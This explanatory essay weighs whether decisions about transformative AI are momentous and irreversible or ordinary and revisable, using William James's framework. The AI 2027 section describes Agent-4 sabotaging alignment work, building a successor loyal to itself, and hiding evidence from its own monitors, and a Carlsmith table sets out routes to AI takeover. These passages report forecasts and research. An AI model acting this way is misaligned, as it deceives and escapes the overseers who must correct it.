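# Are choices about transformative AI momentous, or ordinary technology decisions that can be revised?

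## What makes a choice momentous?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who take this prospect seriously hold the choice-point view, that AI development includes at least one decision that is unique, high-stakes, and hard or impossible to undo. Others hold the normal-technology view, that AI, however powerful, will affect society through slow adoption and many correctable decisions, as electricity did. The best-known defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

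The two views differ, for example, on the decision to let AI systems run AI research without human direction. The systems would design better AI systems, which would then do the research even better, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. On the choice-point view, people hand over the research once, stake their control over the future on that decision, and may be unable to take it back. On the normal-technology view, machines gradually do a larger share of the research, with no single handover, and people keep many later chances to decide where to use the results and under what limits.

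Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, treats the decision whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful as a choice point. In The Guardian's *Ultimate risk AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control* (December 2025), he said humanity will have to make that decision by 2030. Futurism's *Risky Business* repeats his description of it as "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do". He worried that once no person takes part in the process, nobody really knows what the systems are doing.

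As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has yet taken the step. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It is less clear how much this automation speeds up the research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders cannot check the figure because, according to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

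It matters which decision is in question. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two things that public debate tends to conflate: using AI to improve AI, and letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. The first is a long-standing practice in the field. Companies have chosen many times to use AI in their research, and they could use less of it next month. Kaplan's decision is about the second, and the essay calls for laws against it worldwide.

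### James's three distinctions

William James set out a vocabulary for sorting such choices in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture in defence of religious faith. He called anything that someone may propose for belief a "hypothesis", and the decision between two hypotheses an "option". He sorted options in three ways.

An option is living when both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities, and dead otherwise. James told his audience that "be a theosophist or be a Mohammedan" was probably a dead option for them, while "be an agnostic or be a Christian" was a living one, given how they had grown up. Whether a hypothesis is live depends on the person, and James measured it by the person's willingness to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, so a warning that depends on it will hardly be live for them. Both views of AI are live for an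 undecided reader.

An option may also be forced or avoidable. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is avoidable because you can stay at home, and "either love me or hate me" is avoidable because you can be indifferent. But "either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because somebody who declines to choose has gone without it. The wording is a poor guide, since anyone can reword an avoidable option as a forced one ("carry the umbrella out of the house today, or don't"). It is safer to look at what happens if the person does nothing.

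Finally, an option may be momentous or trivial. James called an option trivial when a similar chance will come again, when little depends on the outcome, or when the decision is "reversible if it later prove unwise". For an option to be momentous, the opportunity must be unique, the stake significant and the decision irreversible.

When an option is not momentous, James advised people to keep an open mind until the evidence comes in. He thought this was nearly always right in science. His controversial claim that a person may believe beyond the evidence applies only to options that are living, forced and momentous, and that the intellect cannot settle.

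### The expedition and the chemist

James's example of a momentous option is an invitation from Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian polar explorer, to join an expedition to the North Pole. James wrote that this would "probably" be your only such opportunity. The stake is a share in what he called "the North Pole sort of immortality", and a refusal is final because the ship leaves without you. James added that someone who refuses a unique opportunity loses the prize as surely as someone who tries and fails.

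William James contrasted this with a chemist who finds a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it. If the experiments settle nothing, the chemist is "quit for his loss of time, no vital harm being done". He risks a year's work, but he can drop the project whenever he likes, and he or somebody else can still test the hypothesis next year.

The chemist does not get his year back, though. If reversing a decision meant restoring everything to how it was, no decision would be reversible. James needs only a weaker condition, that the person can return to a position where the other course is still open while losing little compared with what is at stake. Reversibility in this sense comes in degrees. That suits the AI debate, because the choice-point view covers decisions that are very hard to undo as well as those that are impossible to undo.

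The two examples also differ in which answer is irreversible. With Nansen it is mainly saying no, whereas people who hold the choice-point view think that with AI research it is saying yes. A company that keeps its human researchers in charge this year can still hand the research over to AI next year, but it may not be able to undo the handover.

This exposes a weakness in the test. James designed it with prizes in mind, and it gives odd results for disasters. A state with nuclear missiles has a new opportunity to launch them every day, so on a literal reading the option is trivial, which is absurd. We can fix the test by asking whether the opportunity to choose returns after each possible answer. It returns after "not today" but not after a launch. Similarly, a company that can refuse every month to hand over its research loses that choice once it accepts.

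### One failed mark is enough

An option must have all three marks to be momentous, and it is trivial in James's sense if any is missing, however strong the others are. "Trivial" is an unfortunate word, since by his definition a decision that affects every worker in a country is trivial if the country can easily reverse it in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore deny that the choice is momentous even though they accept that the stakes are enormous. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) they insist that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. They disagree with Kaplan about the other two marks. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so individuals, companies and governments have many points at which to intervene. They apply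 this even to AI that improves its own capabilities. If they are right, no single decision in the laboratory determines how AI affects the world outside it.

The normal-technology side can show that a given decision isn't momentous by ruling out just one of the three marks. But the choice-point view claims that *at least one* decision has all three, so examples of decisions that people could correct don't refute it, however many there are. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A momentous decision could arise in military AI or in a less typical outcome, and their account of the median would still be accurate.

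Some arithmetic shows how the conjunction behaves for someone who is unsure. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person considering the handover of AI research has these credences:

- 0.9 that the stake is enormous;
- 0.6 that the opportunity to choose will not come again;
- 0.5 that nobody could undo the decision.

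Her credence that the choice is momentous cannot exceed 0.5, her lowest credence in any of the three marks. The marks are probably not independent, because if nobody can undo the handover, the opportunity to choose does not come again. Irreversibility therefore implies uniqueness, and her credence in both together is 0.5. If the stake is independent of them, her credence that the choice is momentous is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Treating all three marks as independent would give 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, which is 40% lower.

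This is not a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor have long objected to such numbers, and their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from July 2024 on why probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their objection applies to how the 0.9 and the 0.5 were chosen, but the upper limit holds whatever those numbers are.

### Momentous and forced are independent

An option can be forced ("we have to decide now"), momentous ("everything depends on this"), both or neither. Everyday life has examples of all four, but people often confuse forced options with momentous ones.

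| | Forced | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| **Momentous** | The last boat is leaving an island before the volcano erupts: board it or stay. Anyone still hesitating on the quay has stayed. | Two cousins need a kidney and you have one to spare: give it to one or to the other. You may also keep it. |
| **Trivial** | You have to walk to work this minute: take the umbrella or leave it. If you don't decide, you leave it. | Tea or coffee at a café. You may order neither, and the café opens again tomorrow. |

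Nansen's invitation, like the choice about the boat, is momentous. James used the umbrella as an example of a choice that a person could avoid by staying home, but here the walker has to go out, so the choice is forced.

Decisions about AI also fall in different parts of the table, partly because the effect of not deciding depends on who is deciding. If a company never decides whether to hand its research over to AI, its human researchers stay in charge, but if a government never decides whether to allow the handover, most legal systems allow it by default. Both choices are forced, because not deciding has the same effect as picking one of the options. By contrast, the choice between banning advanced AI and racing to build it is avoidable, because a government can permit AI research under human direction and restrict the rest.

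Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives a short game-theoretic analysis of how to choose whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. He also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. A company that holds back decides only for itself. If its rival goes ahead, the world gets recursive self-improvement anyway, and the company's caution delays it less than it would have without a rival.

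### Suspending belief and postponing action

Someone who is undecided about these issues may be suspending judgment, which means considering a question and neither believing nor disbelieving an answer to it. The philosopher Jane Friedman describes it as the "maybe" or "I don't know" option, alongside belief ("yes") and disbelief ("no"). Matthew McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, points out that it is more than the absence of an opinion, since a rock has no opinions and does not suspend judgment. A minister who has read the arguments about recursive self-improvement and remains neutral has suspended judgment, but one who has never heard of it has not.

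Suspending judgment also differs from not acting. Two of James's examples illustrate this, though he used them for other purposes. He noted that law courts have to decide on the best evidence available at the moment. A judge may therefore privately suspend judgment about what really happened and still give a ruling. James also described a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he is not perfectly sure that she will prove an angel once they are married. James remarked that the man loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else. But he loses her by waiting rather than by being unsure, since he could have proposed despite his doubts.

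Selim Berker argued in 2018 that action has no counterpart to suspended judgment, because a person can be neutral in what they believe but not in what they do. Meylan, in *What do we do when we suspend judgement*, replies that if suspending judgment is itself a mental action, this contrast disappears, because a person can do a thing, do its opposite, or refrain from both. When an option is avoidable, refraining from both is a real alternative, as when the kidney goes to neither cousin. When an option is forced, it makes no practical difference who is right, since refraining has the same effect as choosing one of the alternatives.

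James wrote that belief is measured by action, and that a hypothesis is most alive for someone who is willing to act on it irrevocably. By that measure, an undecided person can still act, because an action that she can take back requires less than full belief. James's chemist spent a year on a hypothesis that he believed only "to that extent". A government could forbid the handover of AI research for two years without believing that the handover would be irreversible. It could also be convinced of the danger and do nothing.

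James's criteria raise three questions about AI. The first is whether the opportunity recurs, both for a company that declines this year and for everyone else after some company has accepted. The second is how much is at stake, and for whom. The two sides come closest to agreeing on this question, although "as much as electricity" and "control over the future" are not the same amount. The third is whether anyone can undo the decision. Dismissing human researchers, for example, is harder to undo than keeping them, because the company would have to find them again and they would have to understand the systems built in their absence.

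## Why do some hold that AI presents a choice that comes only once?

People hold the choice-point view for different reasons. Some expect AI research to speed up so much that nobody could correct a mistake in time. Some think engineers will have to solve a particular safety problem on the first attempt that matters. Others worry that whoever controls the most powerful AI could keep that control permanently, or that AI could kill everyone. Each argument has its own premises, so someone who rejects one argument still has to answer the others.

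### When research outruns correction

The threshold argument depends on three premises: AI systems become able to do AI research without people, the research then goes much faster, and people do not get correspondingly faster at noticing and correcting mistakes. If all three hold, a bad decision can do its damage before anyone can reverse it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes this month by month for a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By June 2027, its human researchers wake each morning to find another week's progress. By September, the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. They speed up the search for better algorithms only about 50-fold, or a year's progress every week, because OpenBrain lacks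 the computing power to run enough experiments.

Then OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. When random noise disrupts copies of Agent-4, they do better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. *AI 2027* gives two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills all humans. In the other, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can monitor.

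The vote looks like a momentous option in James's sense, yet the committee could reverse it the next morning. In November Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. Agent-5 then designs much of its own monitoring system and hides any evidence that might make the committee stop. In December the humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried, but they no longer have the information that would make them want to. In this story, they lose the power to undo the decision some time later, and the choice never looks final to the people making it.

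Suppose the committee needs eight weeks to discover a mistake and act on it. At the scenario's pace, research advances in that time as far as it would in eight years at today's pace. Using AI to speed up the monitoring helps only if the monitors keep up. In the scenario they don't, because the older Agent-3 does most of the monitoring and cannot follow what Agent-4 is doing.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters at the AI Futures Project agree with them that growth will be continuous, although the word "threshold" may suggest a sudden jump. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it but nobody would want to ski down. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how steep the growth will be. Writing in 2025, they expected a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. They also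 think slow adoption by hospitals or courts would not delay it, because the loop would run inside a few AI companies that already use their own latest models.

The scenario's assumption of a single leader is one of its weaker parts. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the real companies are close together, that researchers move between them and bring their ideas, and that it is "very wrong" to put the competitors three or more months behind. In the forecasters' later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind. One committee's refusal would then settle very little, because two other companies would soon face the same question. There would be several chances to choose, although a single "yes" might end them.

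Two senior people at Anthropic have given dates for this threshold. Jared Kaplan told The Guardian that humanity must decide by 2030 how much autonomy AI systems should have to develop themselves. He thinks this could set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when humans lose control, and he urged governments and society to take part in the decision. Jack Clark (2026), in his Oxford lecture that May, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, thought AI might begin to build its own successors within two years. He compared this to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head with no outside technology. He predicted that in December 2028 AI systems will be able to design their successors autonomously.

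These are informed guesses by people whose company sells AI. The forecasts also differ on who will decide. In *AI 2027*, a company committee decides in October 2027, whereas in a later interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo discusses a decision that a US president would face in 2028 or 2029. Clark expects individuals and societies to make many decisions about AI rather than a single choice, and he fears that if they start late they will only be able to react, as governments did with COVID. His lecture supports the premise about speed much more than the claim that the choice comes only once.

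If its premises are true, the threshold argument supports the claim that the choice is irreversible and so comes only once. It does not show that the stakes are high, because a change could be fast and impossible to correct and still do little harm.

### Alignment on the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, has long argued that alignment must work on the "first critical try". His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* illustrates why that is hard with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most researchers built networks with sigmoids, complicated mathematical functions that transmit the training signal badly through many layers. Only later did they find and adopt a function that works much better and simply returns the larger of zero and its input. Yudkowsky thinks alignment probably has simple, robust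 solutions too, and that people will face the critical try before they have found them. He did not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat human engineers who had a hundred years and could keep trying.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) found that the phrase "first critical try", read loosely, applies to almost everything. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether somebody has poisoned it, because a person who is wrong about that cannot learn from the mistake. A small experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try with respect to human extinction. Neither is worrying, because failure is so unlikely. The claim that AI alignment involves a first critical try is therefore trivial without the further claim that failure is reasonably likely.

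People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing. Carlsmith attributes this to practice in situations that resemble the dangerous one but where failure does less harm. The argument about AI therefore also needs the premise that developers cannot learn enough from weaker systems before they build one that could take over.

Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans, to say when the critical try would happen. Before any AI has this advantage, people are safe because AI cannot take over, but afterwards their safety depends on AI not choosing to. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could have such an advantage, each with its own first critical try.

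| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | What people could do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over, with no help from other agents. | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent. |
| Coordination | Several agents are able to work together and decide to do so. | Rely less on AI to restrain other AI, and block the channels through which agents could coordinate. |
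| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating. | Little that is easy. Blocking their communication is not enough, since a war or disaster could tempt them all at once. |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating. | Notice and correct each case before the next one. |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI system from gaining a unilateral advantage, and he thinks they may succeed. He is less hopeful about preventing several systems from gaining one by coordinating. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and the two together could then overpower everyone else. If AI development continues unabated, he expects some set of agents to reach that position eventually. Whether there is a critical try at all thus depends partly on decisions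 people make beforehand, which may be quite ordinary.

He adds that developers may not know when the critical try is happening, and that if they succeed, somebody may then build a more powerful system that poses the problem again. Both points count against treating the critical try as a single occasion. Developers will have trained and corrected many weaker systems before the first critical try, which is "first" only in that it is the first attempt at which failure would be final. In James's terms, the opportunity is unique for those who fail, but those who succeed may have to choose again.

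People also disagree about how much developers can learn before the critical try. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that people must get alignment right on that try and the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments. The argument resumed under Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One of his defenders replied that the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*. On this view, showing that earlier experiments teach developers something does not settle the question.

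That reply is fair, but neither side has settled how much developers could learn from AI systems that deceive badly about ones that deceive well. Sam Marks had suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy that relies on such chances, with safeguards that would let a developer catch and fix a misaligned model after building or even deploying it. How much the lessons carry over is an empirical question, and another commenter under *Irretrievability* complained that Yudkowsky's post gave no argument that would establish the amount.

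Having only one attempt does not make failure likely either. Yudkowsky's examples of a single attempt include the Maginot Line, fortifications that France built against Germany and had no chance to rebuild after they failed. But a commenter pointed out that the German attack was also a one-shot plan, and it succeeded.

The critical-try argument supports the view that the choice is irreversible and that the stakes are enormous, because failure means that humans lose control. Its weakest premise is that developers cannot learn enough beforehand. People who find that premise implausible can accept all of Carlsmith's definitions without much alarm.

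### Keeping power or values in place forever

The lock-in argument applies even if developers solve alignment and AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Its premises are that advanced AI could give one group, or one system, more power than everyone else combined, that AI would also remove what normally ends regimes, and that whoever had this power would use it to stay in charge.

Some hold that AI could lock in one set of values because it could remove some of the usual causes of political change, such as rulers dying, heirs disagreeing with them, soldiers refusing orders, and poorer neighbours growing rich. An AI system does not age, and there is no reason to expect an exact copy of it to interpret its instructions differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that digital error correction could preserve a detailed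 statement of someone's values almost perfectly, and that institutions run by AI could pursue those values for millions of years. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) calls the broader idea the Value Lock-In view. He associates it with Yudkowsky and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the goals of the first superintelligence might determine what happens to all the resources humanity could ever reach.

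Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee has power over the fate of humanity, because the superintelligence is aligned to senior officials of OpenBrain and the government. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that a handful of superintelligent systems would control everything, including robot armies and the information that people see. He therefore wants democratic processes to decide what values the systems should have. Someone who expects alignment to be easy has more reason to ask who will control these systems, even though she has less reason to fear extinction.

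The premises about permanence concern institutions that nobody has built, so there is no direct evidence about how long they would last. Hackers or a split among the founders might bring one down. If the premises are right, the argument supports the claims that the choice is irreversible and that the stakes are very large, but it gives less support to the claim that there is only one decision. MacAskill notes that earlier events can matter greatly too, because they shape the values of whoever is alive when the lock-in happens. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, during which people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

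### No second attempt after extinction

The simplest argument is that AI might kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Clark, whose company builds these systems, told his Oxford audience that one can "concoct plausible scenarios" in which this happens. MacAskill cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or an equally permanent collapse. Ord attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence, which amounts to roughly a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI alone. His estimate is a considered personal judgment, since there is no record of past extinctions of this kind from which to calculate a frequency.

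No argument supports irreversibility and high stakes more strongly than the risk of extinction. But only extinction itself is irreversible, as with the nuclear missiles discussed earlier. If a company risks everyone's lives and nothing goes wrong, it can take the same risk again next year. The risk of extinction by itself therefore doesn't single out any particular moment, and the same is true of engineered diseases.

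Those who conclude that the present is a special moment also hold what MacAskill calls the Time of Perils view, that the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall once humanity has become wiser or has spread to other planets. The later fall matters as much as the high risk now, because if the risk stayed at 1% a year forever, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another 500 years, and surviving this decade would protect only a short future. People must also be able to do something about the risk, or they have no choice to make.

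### Are we living at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". MacAskill thinks this is probably false. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time rather than investing them for later. On his reading, Parfit's claim means that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

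If 100 trillion people are still to come, a random one of them has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Before looking at any evidence, you should give yourself the same chance. Evidence then multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if you are among that million than if you are not.

- A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of about 3.
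- Statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive, but here it would raise the probability only to about one in a million.
- Reaching a probability of one in ten would take a factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million.

The case for an AI hinge consists of informal arguments about the future, and he doubts that they deserve much more weight than the trial. He also finds the conclusion fishy, meaning that a better explanation is available. If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, the pack probably wasn't shuffled. Likewise, if you seem to live at the most important time ever, it is more likely that you have made a mistake in your reasoning. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen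 years later.

MacAskill's other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. That person would have done more good by passing money down to us than by spending it on the priorities of the time. People in future centuries will probably know more than we do, so we should expect them to be more influential.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit called this the most dangerous period in history because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population. If extinction is possible, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is the expected value of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions. This can be very different from 1 divided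 by the expected value of *N*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last (*N* = 7,700), and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow (*N* = 10¹⁸). The expected value of *N* is about 0.9 × 10¹⁸, and 1 divided by that is about one in a million trillion. But the expected value of 1/*N* is 0.1 × 1/7,700 plus a negligible amount, or about one in 77,000, which is some 13 orders of magnitude larger.

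This prior is no longer astronomically low, but the hinge remains improbable. Even decisive evidence, with a Bayes factor of 100, would raise a prior of one in 77,000 to only about 0.13%. Nearly all the added prior probability also comes from the case in which humanity dies out soon, where the top million are drawn from only 7.7 billion people.

Mogensen also doubts the inductive argument, because MacAskill's line between spending and investing is unclear. For example, using your time to increase the number of altruists counts as investing, but shaping a society's values in other ways seems to count as spending. And if the good people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the historical trend gives no reason to wait.

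MacAskill's published chapter also answers replies made in comments on an early draft. Ord proposed a prior that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill objects that its results depend heavily on which group one counts, and that it would have placed the most influential people in the past. Greg Lewis argued that, for practical purposes, we need only compare ourselves with people to whom we can pass resources, perhaps over the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts much of this but thinks the restricted claim is still improbable. It is, however, far more probable than the unrestricted one. If each of the next ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the probability that ours is starts at one in ten, and evidence no stronger than that randomised trial raises it to one in four.

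MacAskill concedes that economic growth makes our period unusual. If the world economy grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like today's must be brief. Fast growth also means that people invent things quickly, including any technology on which the future depends. He thinks this is good reason to believe that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are alive now.

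This counts against the strongest version of the choice-point view, in which the arrival of superintelligence settles the entire future of the universe. But for James, an opportunity is unique if it will not come again for the person who has it. Nansen's invitation could have been unique without being the most important in the history of exploration, and a decision about AI could be momentous even if people in the year 2500 face a bigger one. MacAskill's low prior applies to a claim about how our time ranks against others in importance, and most of the choice-point view does not need that claim.

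### What would still hold if progress were slow

A few of the premises do not depend on facts about AI. If a failure kills or permanently disempowers everyone, nobody can learn from it or try again. The other premises are empirical: that AI can take over its own research, that some system or group could overpower everyone else, that lessons from weak systems do not apply to strong ones, and that digital institutions could preserve a set of values for thousands of years.

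Only the threshold argument needs progress to be fast. If automation made research 1.5 times as fast instead of 50 times, a committee that took eight weeks to correct a mistake would have to deal with twelve weeks' worth of research at the old pace, which it could probably handle. The critical try would still come, but developers would have more experience by then. This is part of the reasoning behind a July 2026 proposal, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), to spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year.

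Lock-in and extinction depend on what AI can do, and a system that could kill everyone would be as lethal in 2090 as in 2030. Slow progress would give rivals time to organise against a would-be dictator and engineers time to build defences. It would also make it harder to say when anyone chose the outcome, because the outcome might come from a long series of decisions that each looked correctable at the time, rather than from a vote like OpenBrain's.

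## Why do others hold that decisions about AI are gradual, revisable and spread among many people?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the outcome to come from a long series of decisions, but they think people will have time to correct the bad ones. They reason from a model of how an economy changes when it adopts a general-purpose technology, one that finds uses in most industries, like steam power or electricity. In this model, after a better AI system is built, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work, which takes decades.

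### Four stages from a better model to a changed economy

The standard theory of how innovations spread has three stages: invention, innovation (making products from the invention) and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the technology and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, making four stages in total. Narayanan's slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology* list what slows each stage and how researchers can measure it.

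| Stage | In software engineering | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models get better at writing code. | Researchers herd around popular ideas. | Benchmarks |
| Products | Companies build coding agents on top of the models. | Capable models can be unreliable, and some lessons come only from use. | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI |
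| Early adoption | Programmers try the agents and learn to use them well. | People need time to learn, and they worry about safety. | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise around software made for each team. | Organisations, laws and norms have to change. | Economic indicators |

Researchers' tendency to follow one another can hold back even the first stage. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for decades AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems.

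In his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains why a capable model may still make a poor product. Suppose a coding agent completes 70% of the tasks in a test. If it always succeeds at the same kinds of task, a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. If it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes the two cases, and that reliability has improved far less than accuracy.

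Some products also improve only through use. Self-driving cars had to drive on real roads to collect the data needed to improve them. Companies could expand the trials only as fast as safety allowed, so the process took over two decades.

In the third stage, programmers first tried "vibe coding", describing what they wanted and letting the AI write the program. They found this a poor way to build software that customers depend on, and have since developed more careful ways of working with agents.

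Narayanan thinks that the fourth stage has not really begun, even in software. At present a company writes one large program, and thousands of clients adjust their work to fit it. If agents could write ten million lines of code without many bugs, it would make more sense to write different software for each client. In an interview with Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan imagined developers working with each client and generating the software on the spot. Software companies might disappear as their clients took over the work. He calls this speculation, but he expects any such change to take decades, however fast the models improve.

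Part of the reason is that AI speeds up only some of the work. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for it. He estimates that coding was about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a project would take two-thirds as long, so engineers would be 1.5 times as productive. To gain more, a firm would have to change how it decides what to build and how it delivers the result. Narayanan thinks those parts of the job are growing as code becomes easier to produce. The calculation assumes that AI does not become able to do those parts too.

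### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, with gears and belts to carry its power to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners tried to replace the steam boiler with an electric generator and leave everything else in place, which did not work well. The gains came once they realised that electricity could take power wherever they needed it, so they could lay out the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and governments had to write new labour laws. Narayanan says it took 40 years to develop this way of working.

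In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of factory electrification to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly in his own time, despite a wave of innovations in microelectronics. As Newport summarises the main finding in *On the Dynamo and Email*, the right way to electrify a factory was, with hindsight, obviously to put a small motor on each machine, but owners took decades to do it.

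The gains from steam also came slowly. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, add that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3%. This growth was remarkable because it continued for decades.

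These cases are good evidence that people benefit from a general-purpose technology only after they reorganise around it, but weaker evidence about how long that will take with AI. Factory owners had to move heavy machinery and sometimes rebuild, whereas a software firm can just change its procedures. But some organisations change more slowly than factories did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

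A slow start does not settle whether AI's effects will be gradual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lack of an effect on the wider economy so far: organisations may be adopting AI slowly, or they may be at the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which productivity stagnates while firms reorganise and then rises steeply.

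### Why no result in a laboratory would settle the outcome

If the four-stage model is right, no AI company will decide the future on the day it builds a particular system. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people usually define as AI that matches or outperforms humans at a wide range of tasks. They think AGI will lack the two properties that made the atomic bomb a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project, although many people see AGI as the same kind of milestone. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use had an immediate effect on the war.

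Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can test an AI system for this in a laboratory, because it depends on what people allow the system to do. For instance, an AI system cannot outperform a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients. People could therefore recognise AGI only after they had put it to work across the economy. They think that if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, businesses and governments should not do anything differently.

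They also doubt that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, and most of the relevant people work for private companies, so secrets get out. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They think how well a country uses AI matters more, and cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that this determined which countries gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies.

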